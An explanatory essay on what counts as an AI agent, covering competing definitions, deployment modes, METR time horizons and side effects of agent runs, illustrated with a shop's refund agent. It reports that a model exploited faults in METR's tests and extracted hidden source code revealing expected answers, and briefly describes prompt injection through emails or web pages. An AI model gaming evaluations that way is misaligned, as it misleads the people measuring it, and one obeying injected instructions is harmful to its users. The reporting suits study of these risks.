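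For this reason, Anthropic's usage study treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which depends on the model, the user and the product together. The website of the AI Agent Index (2025), a public catalogue of agents, similarly puts business agents at autonomy levels 1 to 2 while someone is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use.

A catalogue has to decide what to include, so the Index turns these degrees back into a yes-or-no test. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics and left out systems that weren't meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. The latest edition, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, has four agency criteria, and a system must meet all of them:

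- It reaches at least level 2 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, where user and agent plan and carry out the work together.
- It can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, starting from a general description of the task.
- It has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The write-access requirement is the only one that concerns effects on the world, and its threshold is low. An agent meets it whether it can write to one empty folder or to a company's customer records. A separate "impact" requirement concerns the prominence of the product or its developer, and a company worth $1 billion or more satisfies it.

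The Index includes 30 of the 95 systems that Staufer and colleagues considered. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, where customers typically build workflows with agentic actions at some steps. Under Anthropic's distinction, whether such a platform produces agents or workflows would depend on what each customer built.

### Six borderline cases

Some ordinary systems count as agents under one of these definitions but not another. In the table below, the workflow uses a model to label each incoming email as a complaint or a question, and a program then files the email under that label. The research agent can search and read but has no tool for changing anything. The trading program buys and sells shares by fixed rules and contains no language model.

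| System | The two textbooks | Tools in a loop | Anthropic's usage study | OpenAI | Staufer and colleagues | What it can change directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | The heating |
| Workflow with one model step | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | Where emails are filed |
| Chatbot with web search | Yes | Yes, if it can search again after reading the results | Probably | Unclear | No | Almost nothing |
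| Read-only research agent | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can also do other work | Files, and anything its commands can reach |
| Trading program | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | Shares and money |

The textbooks include all six, but their definitions are so broad that they would also include a calculator or the wind. *Agents* even lists "a computer program that buys and sells". The trading program also meets Willison's definition, except that it has no language model. It reads prices, places an order, reads the confirmation and repeats this to make a profit. Even without a language model, it could lose far more money than most coding agents.

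The thermostat arguably fits the wording in OpenAI's press material, because it does work independently on behalf of the user, but it doesn't fit Altman's, because it isn't an "AI system". Staufer and colleagues exclude both the thermostat and the trading program because neither can take on a new task.

The email workflow doesn't meet the loop definition because the model never learns what happened to the email. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A workflow can similarly carry on after an error its programmers didn't plan for. An agent's model would receive the error message and could try something else, though it might still choose badly. LangChain's definition could include the email workflow, if choosing a label counts as deciding the control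 flow.

Whether the chatbot and the research agent count as agents depends on whether reading counts as acting. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives fetching information from a website as an example of an action. Anthropic's usage study lists calling an external API as an action, and a web search normally involves such a call. But Staufer and colleagues exclude chatbots with web search because these chatbots mainly retrieve and summarise. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also contrasts agents with simple question-and-answer chatbots, and gives running code and managing files as examples of what agents can do beyond answering questions.

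Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account is harder to apply here. They give an efficacy score of 0 to systems that can only observe, and write that something unable to influence its environment isn't an agent. But they give ChatGPT-3.5 a score of 2 because its answers influence people. A research agent's report can influence people too, so the agent should probably score more than 0. Even its searches have small effects, since each query goes from the user's computer to another company's server.

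All the definitions include at least some coding agents. Staufer and colleagues count Claude Code because it can use code to do many other kinds of work, but leave out GitHub Copilot because it is only for coding. Breadth is a reasonable criterion for a catalogue, but a narrow coding agent can delete the same files as a general one.

### What the loop definition leaves out

The last column of the table is mostly unrelated to the loop column. The loop definition counts two systems that change almost nothing as agents and excludes one that moves money. The definition describes how a system works, but the harm a system can do depends much more on what its tools can reach.

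Adding a single tool shows how the loop definition differs from Staufer and colleagues' write-access criterion. Suppose a programmer gives a chatbot with no tools a calculator that it can use repeatedly. The chatbot is now a language model calling a tool in a loop, so it has become an agent under the loop definition. But the calculator is a pure function, so the chatbot still can't change anything and wouldn't meet the write-access criterion. Now suppose the programmer gives the read-only research agent a tool for running commands on the user's computer. It was already an agent under the loop definition, but it would now also meet the write-access criterion, because it can delete the user's files.

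A system can also have many side effects without a loop. Suppose the shop's program puts 200 double charges into the context and calls the model once. The model writes 200 refund calls in a single reply, and the program executes them all. This isn't an agent in Willison's sense, because no result goes back to the model, but it has refunded 200 customers. If the list was wrong, the shop has lost up to 200 payments, and the model had no chance to detect the error after the first refund.

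Willison's one-sentence definition also doesn't specify who chooses the tools. A program could run a set of tests, send any failures to a model for correction and repeat this until the tests pass. That uses a model and a tool in a loop to reach a goal, but the code determines every step in advance, so Anthropic would call it a workflow. Willison makes clear in his explanation that the model is supposed to request the actions.

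An agent whose goal has no end is also an unclear case. An agent that watches an inbox for urgent messages, for example, may have to run for years. One can treat each message as a separate run with its own stopping point, but then the program that starts those runs isn't part of the agent, even though it determines how often the agent acts.

An engineer could fairly reply that a definition for builders doesn't need to measure risk. Programmers find the word "database" useful even though it doesn't specify whether the records are medical histories or recipes. Willison wanted a word that people could use without stopping to explain it. When an engineer describes a system as a model calling tools in a loop, other engineers know that it needs a rule for stopping, that its context will grow and that early mistakes can affect later steps. This is true whether the tools move money or only add numbers.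 Chan and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, wanted instead to anticipate harm and decide how much oversight a system needs.

This reply is convincing when only builders use the word. It is much weaker when someone uses their definition to decide which systems need checking, as might happen in a company's security policy or a law. A company that reviewed only "agents" would examine the chatbot with the calculator and ignore both the trading program and the 200 refunds. Counting agents wouldn't help much either. Boris Mann, in a remark that Willison collected in May 2026, called "11 AI agents" meaningless, about as informative as "11 spreadsheets" or "11 browser tabs".

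A reviewer would learn more from a list of the tools that shows what each one can change and which calls need a person's approval. That list can change even if the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile with different tools or in a different environment, and they ask when one agent becomes a different agent. They don't settle the question, but they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

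## Goals and deployment modes

The same model with the same tools can have very different effects depending on what someone asks for and how they set up the run. An employee at the shop who asks an agent to correct one price can check the result in a few seconds. If they ask it to keep every price in line with a competitor's, the agent may still be changing prices overnight.

### From one edit to a standing instruction

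Here are three instructions the shop might give an agent:

- "In `prices.py`, change the tax rate from 20% to 21%."
- "Find out why we sometimes charge customers twice, and fix it."
- "Watch the support inbox and tell me when something urgent arrives."

The tax instruction specifies the file, the old value and the new one. A programmer can check the work by comparing the file before and after the edit. Any change other than replacing the old value with the new one is a mistake.

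The request about double charges describes a result and leaves the steps to the agent, which may have to read dozens of files, reproduce the fault and choose between several reasonable repairs. It's also hard to know when the work is done, because if the fault appears about once a week, an hour without a double charge is very little evidence that it's fixed.

The inbox request is a **standing instruction**, meaning that no single result completes it. If the agent raises a needless alarm, the employee will notice at once, but if it misses an urgent message, that message may sit in the inbox until a customer complains.

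The best data on what people ask agents to do comes from coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A session is one conversation, which usually contains several runs. A model classified each transcript as one of nine kinds of work. The table combines some of these.

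| Main purpose of the session | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 17% |
| Understanding a system or planning a change | 14% |
| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

Even with a coding agent, 44% of sessions were mainly about something other than writing, fixing or testing code. Over the seven months, fixing fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and documents together rose from about 10% to 20%. The growth in operating software matters most for side effects, because deploying a program can affect its users immediately, while editing a file on a programmer's computer usually can't.

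Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from this study, though it describes such use as a substantial share of activity. The study would therefore include few standing instructions. They appear in the company's separate sample of tool calls, where some agents monitor email for urgent business messages and others periodically check that a computer system is working.

### Who sets the goal

In the refund example, the employee typed the request, but the context also included the shop's instructions, which a developer had written earlier. Suppose those instructions forbid refunds above €100 without a manager's approval. An employee who asks for a €150 refund may never have seen that rule, and the model has to work out which instruction takes priority. If the shop wants the limit to hold every time, a programmer should enforce it in the harness or at the payment company, because text in the context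 can influence the model but can't guarantee what it does.

Some agents run without a user. A developer might write "draft a reply to each new support email", and each new email starts a run. The email is only material for the task, but it enters the same context as the developer's instruction. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in an email or on a web page, a technique called **prompt injection**. At its release, OpenAI's Operator had a second model that could pause the run if it detected suspicious content on the screen. Willison doubted that this and OpenAI's other defences would be enough.

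A model can also set the goal, as when a main agent starts a subagent. Anthropic's engineers, whom Willison quotes, concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. The main agent can easily leave out a boundary when it delegates the work. If it omits the employee's instruction "don't email any customers", the subagent's model won't receive it. A harness that withholds the email tool from the subagent would avoid this problem.

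Zhu and Cai distinguish three parties: the person or institution that delegates a goal, the person who operates the agent and may approve its actions or stop it, and the people its actions affect. At the shop, these could be the owner, the employee and the customer. Zhu and Cai argue that people like the customer, who never asked for an agent, need their own ways to learn what happened, contest it and obtain a remedy.

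### What an instruction leaves out

The instruction "Fix the double charges" doesn't specify which files the agent may edit, whether it should refund customers already charged twice, or whether it should deploy the fix. The agent can fill such a gap by looking for the answer, asking somebody or making an assumption. It can find the right file by searching the code, but it should ask about refunds because it is unlikely to find out what the owner wants from any file.

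Anthropic measured how users and Claude divided these choices. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. People use agents largely to hand off execution. The roughly 30% of planning decisions that Claude made deserve more attention, because a wrong choice there can produce well-written code that the user didn't want.

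In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, each of which started a run of about ten actions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task got more work from each prompt. Sessions that the model rated as novice had about five actions and 600 words of output per prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for expert sessions. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. From novice to expert, that adds up to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, much smaller differences than in the raw figures.

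Expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to get what they wanted and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and higher levels. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

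When a task leaves a gap, Claude Code often stops to ask the user. Anthropic's earlier usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined 500,000 completed runs and 500,000 interruptions by users. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that Claude had often filled a gap wrongly or missed one.

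On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic saw this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautioned that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also classified the sessions in this study, so the percentages depend on its interpretation.

### Interactive and one-shot runs

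In an **interactive** run, a person starts the agent and stays available while it works. For example, a programmer using Claude Code in a terminal starts each run with a prompt. The agent works on the programmer's files, usually with the programmer's access rights. During the run, the programmer can approve actions, answer questions or interrupt. When the run ends, the programmer can continue the conversation with another prompt.

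Most of these runs are short. Anthropic measured how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. It calls this period a "turn", which corresponds to a run as defined here. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

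Better models probably don't explain all of that increase, because it was smooth and didn't jump with each new release. Anthropic suggests that regular users also came to trust the product more and attempted more ambitious work. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. Minutes are also an imperfect measure of independence, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

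By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

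These two trends are consistent, because users who turn approval off can no longer refuse a bad action before it happens and have to interrupt the agent while it is working. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. The company acknowledges that these users may also be giving it harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the start.

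This change in supervision makes side effects harder to prevent, because an interruption, unlike approval, usually comes after the agent has taken at least one action. That may not matter much if the agent has edited a file and the programmer has kept a copy. But if the agent has emailed 50 customers, an interruption can only prevent further emails.

Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The later study of 400,000 sessions extends to April 2026 but counts actions per prompt instead of minutes. Neither study covers models released since then, so current runs may well be longer.

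A **one-shot** run receives its whole instruction at the start, and nobody is there to answer questions or correct a misunderstanding halfway through. A script, a timer or an event such as a failed software test can start it. It uses whatever files and credentials the programmer gave that script. An operator or a time limit can stop the program. Afterward, the edited files and the final output remain, but the context disappears unless the harness saves it.

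Questions often cause trouble in this mode. If the model asks "Which of these two customers did you mean?", the loop stops just as it does after a final report, so a carelessly written script could mark the task as finished. Telling the model never to ask questions prevents this error but makes the model more likely to guess. A safer script would require the final message to state whether the work is complete, then check the files or records itself.

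Permissions cause a similar problem. If the script requires approval for each command, the run gets stuck at the first one. If the programmer turns approval off, nobody reviews commands before they run. The programmer can instead decide in advance which commands the agent may use, though this requires knowing roughly what the task involves.

### Local and cloud runs

Whether a run is **local** or **cloud** depends on where its tools run. The model usually runs on the provider's servers in both cases.

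A local agent works directly on the user's computer. It can use files that exist nowhere else, including unfinished work, and programs the user is already logged in to. That makes setup easy, but the agent may be able to reach much more than the task requires. If the shop's programmer starts an agent to tidy one folder, it might also find the key for the live payment account in another. The user can stop the agent from the keyboard or by turning off the computer, but its changes to the disk remain.

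A cloud coding agent typically works on a copy of the code on the provider's computer. The user submits a task on a website and can then close the laptop. Later, the user receives a **pull request**, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before adding them to the shared code. Willison liked the name "asynchronous coding agent", which Google used in August 2025 for its product Jules. He described Jules as Google's version of OpenAI's hosted Codex, which also submits pull requests.

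With this arrangement, a bad edit stays in a copy until a person accepts it. The provider can delete the copy when the run ends, leaving the proposal and a record of the work. The typical problems differ from those of a local run. The copy may lack a password, a database or a file that exists only on the programmer's laptop, so the agent can't test its repair properly. Colleagues may change the same code while the agent is working, so a correct proposal may no longer fit. A reviewer who returns to ten pull requests may not read any of them carefully.

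An agent running in the cloud can still affect the outside world. OpenAI hosted Operator's browser on its own servers, which kept the agent away from the user's files, but it still visited real websites and made real purchases. Willison advised starting a fresh session for each task so that the agent couldn't use accounts from an earlier one. For a purchase, he suggested letting it get as far as the checkout, then entering the payment details and wiping the session immediately afterwards.

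Zhu and Cai treat an agent's connection to its environment as a separate dimension from its authority and persistence. A huge generated landscape may run inside a simulator that a researcher can reset, while one short API call can change a live bank account. The computer's location is a poor guide to risk, because a sandbox can limit a local run as well as a cloud one.

### Short runs and long-running agents

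"Long-running" can describe a single run that works for hours on one goal, or an agent that stays in service for months and starts a new run whenever something happens. The two kinds fail in different ways.

In a single long run, compaction may lose an instruction. The information the agent has read can also go out of date. An agent that reads a list of orders at nine o'clock and acts on it at noon may refund an order that an employee has already handled. Checking the order again just before the refund would reduce that risk.

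An agent in continuous service may also use a **heartbeat**, a timer that starts a run at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the shop's inbox agent would start 48 runs a day, or 17,520 a year. If one run in a thousand made a serious mistake, the agent would make about 18 serious mistakes a year, most likely with nobody watching.

To stop such an agent, the owner has to turn off the timer or withdraw the agent's credentials. If the owner stops only the current run, the timer will start another within half an hour. Runs can also overlap. If one takes 40 minutes and the next starts after 30, both may reply to the same email unless the harness allows only one run at a time or marks each message as taken.

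Zhu and Cai list several things that can persist: the conversation, memories of earlier episodes, a record from which a task can resume, a learned skill and the authority to act. They warn against treating these as interchangeable. An inbox agent might lose its memory of a customer but keep permission to send email in the shop's name. Or an employee might set up the agent with their own account and then leave the shop, and the credentials would still work. This is less of a problem in a short interactive run, because the person who gave the instruction is usually still there when it ends.

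### The same product in several modes

The table below places four common setups from 2026 along the three axes. It describes typical use, since users can change many of the details.

| Product and setup | Interaction | Where the tools run | Duration | What starts a run | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal | Interactive | The user's computer | Often under a minute, sometimes much longer | A typed prompt | Edited files and a conversation the user can continue |
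| Claude Code called from a script | One-shot | Wherever the script runs | Depends on the task and any time limit | The script, which a timer or event may trigger | Edited files and the script's output |
| Codex as a cloud coding agent | Mostly one-shot, with later follow-up | OpenAI's servers | Depends on the task | A task the user submits | A proposed change for review |
| OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent | Both | The owner's computer or a rented server | In service continuously, through many runs | A message or a timer | Notes, credentials and the next scheduled run |

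Two of the rows describe the same product, Claude Code. If security reviewers approve it after watching a programmer use it in a terminal, they haven't examined what happens when a script starts it at night with approvals turned off.

Developers are also adding more modes to each product. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists `/loop`, `/background` and `/schedule` for Claude Code, and local threads, cloud threads and Automations for Codex. It also describes setups at the far end of this range, where a coordinating program takes jobs from a backlog or a schedule and people step in only when something fails. This resembles how a manager handles exceptions, but it works only if the system can detect its own failures. For example, no one would be alerted to the missed message in the support inbox, because the system would not have detected it.

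### Why a time horizon is not a running time

News reports often describe AI progress by the length of task a model can complete. The figure usually comes from the nonprofit METR, which tests models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's **50% time horizon** as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This is different from how long an agent can work alone, though the two are easy to confuse.

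METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, one can write the curve as

```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

where p is the chance of success and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A higher standard gives a shorter horizon. If β were 1, for instance, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 10 hours.

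This formula doesn't include the agent's own working time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By the same reasoning, an agent that has watched an inbox for a year has done many short tasks, so we can't infer its horizon from how long it has been running.

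This also explains why two figures from early 2026 seem to conflict. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code run in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned against comparing the two directly. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in a test without human involvement, while the run length is clock time in a product where Claude asks questions and people interrupt. Anthropic still concluded that users were giving the agent less independence than it could handle.

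The horizon has since grown much longer. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It cites The Information for both figures.

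Exact values at this length are hard to establish. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks then included few very long ones. The November update added longer tasks. Cheating also makes the values hard to establish. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

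Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans don't represent equal gains in AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

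METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, unlike much ordinary work. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

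Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is very large. At an 80% success rate, Naam's METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates convert a general capability score into a time horizon, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. The comparison is a stronger argument against extrapolating from benchmarks to office work than against METR's own measurements.

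Even an accurate horizon for ordinary work wouldn't tell the shop how long to leave an agent alone. Zhu and Cai point out that human completion time is a proxy for complexity, not a measure of how long an agent can safely go unattended. Refunding a charge takes a person perhaps a minute, so it's well within the horizon of any current model. But an agent that misread its instructions could refund hundreds of the wrong customers while the employee was at lunch.

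## What a pure function guarantees and an agent run does not

If the shop's `add_tax` function uses the wrong rate, a programmer can correct the rate and run it again, and the earlier results do no harm unless somebody has used them. An agent that has refunded the wrong customers has already moved the money, and running it again with better instructions won't bring the money back. Purity guarantees that programmers can safely rerun a function, store its results and reorder calls to it. An agent's run has none of these guarantees, even though the model inside it is close to pure.

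### What purity guarantees

A pure function always gives the same output for the same input. For example, `add_tax(50)` returns 60 whether it runs today or next year. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987), an MIT doctoral thesis, explains that the value of such code depends only on its variables, so it doesn't matter when a program computes it. An agent's run also depends on what its tools read. If an employee types the same request about customer 1182 on Monday and on Friday, the results may differ because the payment company's list of charges may have changed.

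MCP makes some of this dependence visible. The protocol has no sessions, so a server can't use the connection to link one call to the next. Its current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a server with a shopping basket return an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in each later call. The identifier specifies which basket to use, but the basket's contents may still change between two identical calls.

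A program can also store a pure function's results in a table and look them up instead of computing them again, which programmers call **memoization**. If a program did this with `add_tax_and_charge` and a customer bought a second item at the same price, the program would find 60 in the table and not charge the card for it. Storing an agent's final report would fail in the same way. If the shop charged customer 1182 twice again next month, the employee could repeat the request and receive last month's report, while the new duplicate charge remained on the card.

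The caching that makes long runs cheaper avoids this problem because it stores only the model's computation on earlier text, which nothing outside can change. Engineers often set an expiry time for cached information that does change. An MCP server can do this for its list of tools, which expires after five minutes in the specification's example.

Repeating a pure call takes time but has no other effect. If a computer crashes halfway through calculating 10,000 prices, the program can start again from the beginning. If a harness crashes after the refund but before the email, starting again may refund the customer twice. Lucassen notes that code is generally unsafe to repeat if it reads and writes the same part of memory. Agents often work this way, for example when they list charges and then refund one, or read a file and then edit it.

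Purity also lets a program make calls in any order, or all at once. In Lucassen's terms, two pieces of code **interfere** if one may write to a place that the other may read or write. Pure functions write nothing, so they never interfere with each other. In the refund run, listing the charges and issuing the refund interfere because a refund can change what the list contains, but writing the log entry and sending the email don't interfere with each other.

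That test is only reliable if nothing else is running. Lucassen shows that when a third program runs at the same time, changing the order of two steps can matter even if they share no memory. Employees and customers also act while an agent works. If the agent sent the email before writing the log entry, the customer might phone at once, and the employee who answered would find no refund in the log.

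Finally, a pure call leaves nothing behind except its result, so a programmer can safely stop it halfway or discard the result. Stopping the refund run halfway can leave a refund issued but no email sent.

### The model is nearly pure, but the run is not

A language model's computation is close to a pure function. It takes a text and returns a probability for each token that could come next, and the same text should give the same probabilities every time. Given "the cat sat on the", a model might assign 90% to "mat" and small shares to thousands of other tokens. The serving software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

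*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses this description in a small programming language for agents. Each response is a random sample from the model's distribution, given the conversation so far. The harness is deterministic apart from this randomness, which it takes as a separate input. A computer-checked proof shows that choosing this input at random and then running the harness gives the same probabilities as the language's definition. All the randomness can therefore come from that input, and a harness that records the model's replies can reproduce its own behaviour exactly.

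A setting called **temperature** controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the text repeatable, but in practice the text can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change how many requests the server processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025).

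Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A different number of requests can change the order of such additions inside the model. The resulting error is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Thinking Machines published code to address the problem.

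Even a perfectly repeatable model wouldn't make a run repeatable. With c₀ for the starting context, s₀ for the starting world state and u for all the random choices, one can write a run as

```
(report, sₙ) = run(c₀, s₀, u)
```

where sₙ is the world state at the end. In this form the run is a pure function, as long as nobody else changes anything while it is under way. A simulator can use it this way, because a researcher can reset the simulated world to s₀. The shop can't reset its payment account or the customer's inbox. Its second run starts from sₙ, or from whatever sₙ has become since.

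### The same refund twice

In the first refund run, the agent refunded `ch_2`, added a line to `refunds.log` and emailed the customer. There are two ways to repeat the run. A **replay** repeats the four recorded tool calls without calling the model. A **fresh run** gives the agent the employee's original request in a new context. The outcome depends on the payment company's rules, so the table gives two possible rules for each case.

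| Repeat | Assumption about the payment company | Money | Log | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | It rejects a second refund of the same charge | No change | Second line | Second email |
| Replay | It carries out every refund request | Another €40 refunded | Second line, with the wrong refund number | Second email |
| Fresh run | Its list shows which charges it has refunded | Probably no change | Possibly a second line | Possibly a second email |
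| Fresh run | Its list shows only the charges | Possibly another €40 refunded | Probably a second line | Probably a second email |

In the first case, the payment company returns an error, but no model reads it, so the replay continues and the customer receives a second email about a refund. In the second, the customer gets the order for free. The log entry contains `re_9`, the number of the first refund, though the new refund would have its own number. An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, could prevent the second refund. It wouldn't affect the log, and the second email would still go out unless the mail service also used a key.

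A fresh run can respond to what has changed, but only if a tool shows the change. When the list marks `ch_2` as refunded, a capable model will probably not refund it again. The request also included a log entry and an email, but none of the agent's four tools can read the log or the sent mail, so the model can't check whether the first run completed those steps. It may repeat them or ask the employee.

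When the list shows only the charges, the model's second call has the same context as in the first run, so the model will probably request a refund again. Either €40 charge could count as the duplicate. A rule against refunding a charge twice prevents the loss if the model picks `ch_2`, but not if it picks `ch_1`, which the shop has never refunded. A small variation in the model's text could therefore cost the shop €40.

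### Labelling code by its effects

Most real programs mix pure code with code that has side effects, and the guarantees still hold for the pure parts. An **effect system** identifies those parts by labelling each piece of code with what it may read and change. Lucassen and Gifford developed the idea for parallel computers in *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988), to show which parts of a program had to wait for others.

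A label in Lucassen's thesis gives the kind of effect (allocating, reading or writing memory) and the region where it may happen. A **region** is a named set of memory locations. Lucassen first considered naming the locations themselves, but they often don't exist until the program runs. Variable names don't work well either, because two variables can refer to the same location.

Lucassen's regions are parts of a program's memory, but the notation extends easily to the shop's files and accounts:

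```
add_tax                no effects
add_tax_and_save       WRITE totals
add_tax_and_charge     READ accounts, WRITE accounts
```

A compiler, the program that translates code for the computer, can use these labels to determine that saving one total and charging for another don't interfere. Hammel and Gifford (1988) tested this on five programs. Three had no side effects to restrict the order of their steps. The labels let the compiler make the other two, a DNA sequence matcher and an interpreter for another programming language, run at least 1.7 times as fast.

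The labels have to be cautious because the compiler can't always determine in advance which of two things a program will do. Lucassen's system therefore combines the effects of both. The same reasoning gives an agent a very broad label. Any of its tools might be called during a run, so the only safe label before the run starts combines the effects of all of them. If one of the tools runs arbitrary commands, the label has to include everything those commands can reach.

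Later effect systems made the labels easier for programmers to read. Tate and Leijen (2010) used broad categories such as `pure` and `io` (input and output). *Koka* (Leijen, 2013) described a programming language in which a function's type lists its possible side effects along with what it takes and returns. The compiler works out the effects from the code, so a programmer can't label a function pure if it writes to a file.

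### Keeping effects at the edge

Functional programmers also write most of a program as pure functions and confine side effects to a thin outer layer, so that few parts need such labels. In the coffee example, a pure function returns a description of a charge, and the outer layer contacts the payment company.

In an agent, the harness is that outer layer, so engineers can record, limit or refuse actions in one place. They can also test the harness and the model separately, using recorded model replies for the harness and simulated tools for the model.

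The arrangement is weaker than in an ordinary functional program, however. A pure function can return a complete list of charges for someone to check before any money moves. An agent's model usually proposes one step and waits for the result before proposing the next. The refund has already happened by the time the model writes the email, so a reviewer who approves each call separately never sees the whole plan in advance. Asking the model for a plan first would help, but the results may give the agent good reasons to depart from it.

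### Four labels for tools

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies the idea of an effect system to agents. Its test environment, EffectWorld, gives each tool one of four labels, each with a rule.

| Label | What a call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its inputs | Turning "next Friday" into a date | Skip the call if the answer is already available |
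| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Finding events, searching products | Don't repeat the call unless a write has happened since |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving an event, adding to a basket | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email, paying | Propose the action and wait for the user to confirm |

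The difference between the last two depends on an action's consequences outside the computer. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient may have read it. A separate flag shows whether the tool is idempotent. Cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, while adding an item to a basket is neither. Each tool also has a **footprint**, a list of the records it reads and writes, much like Lucassen's regions.

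EffectWorld's "pure" label for a tool that returns the current date is questionable, because the tool's output changes at midnight. This hardly matters in a short simulation, but an agent that ran overnight and reused yesterday's date could make mistakes.

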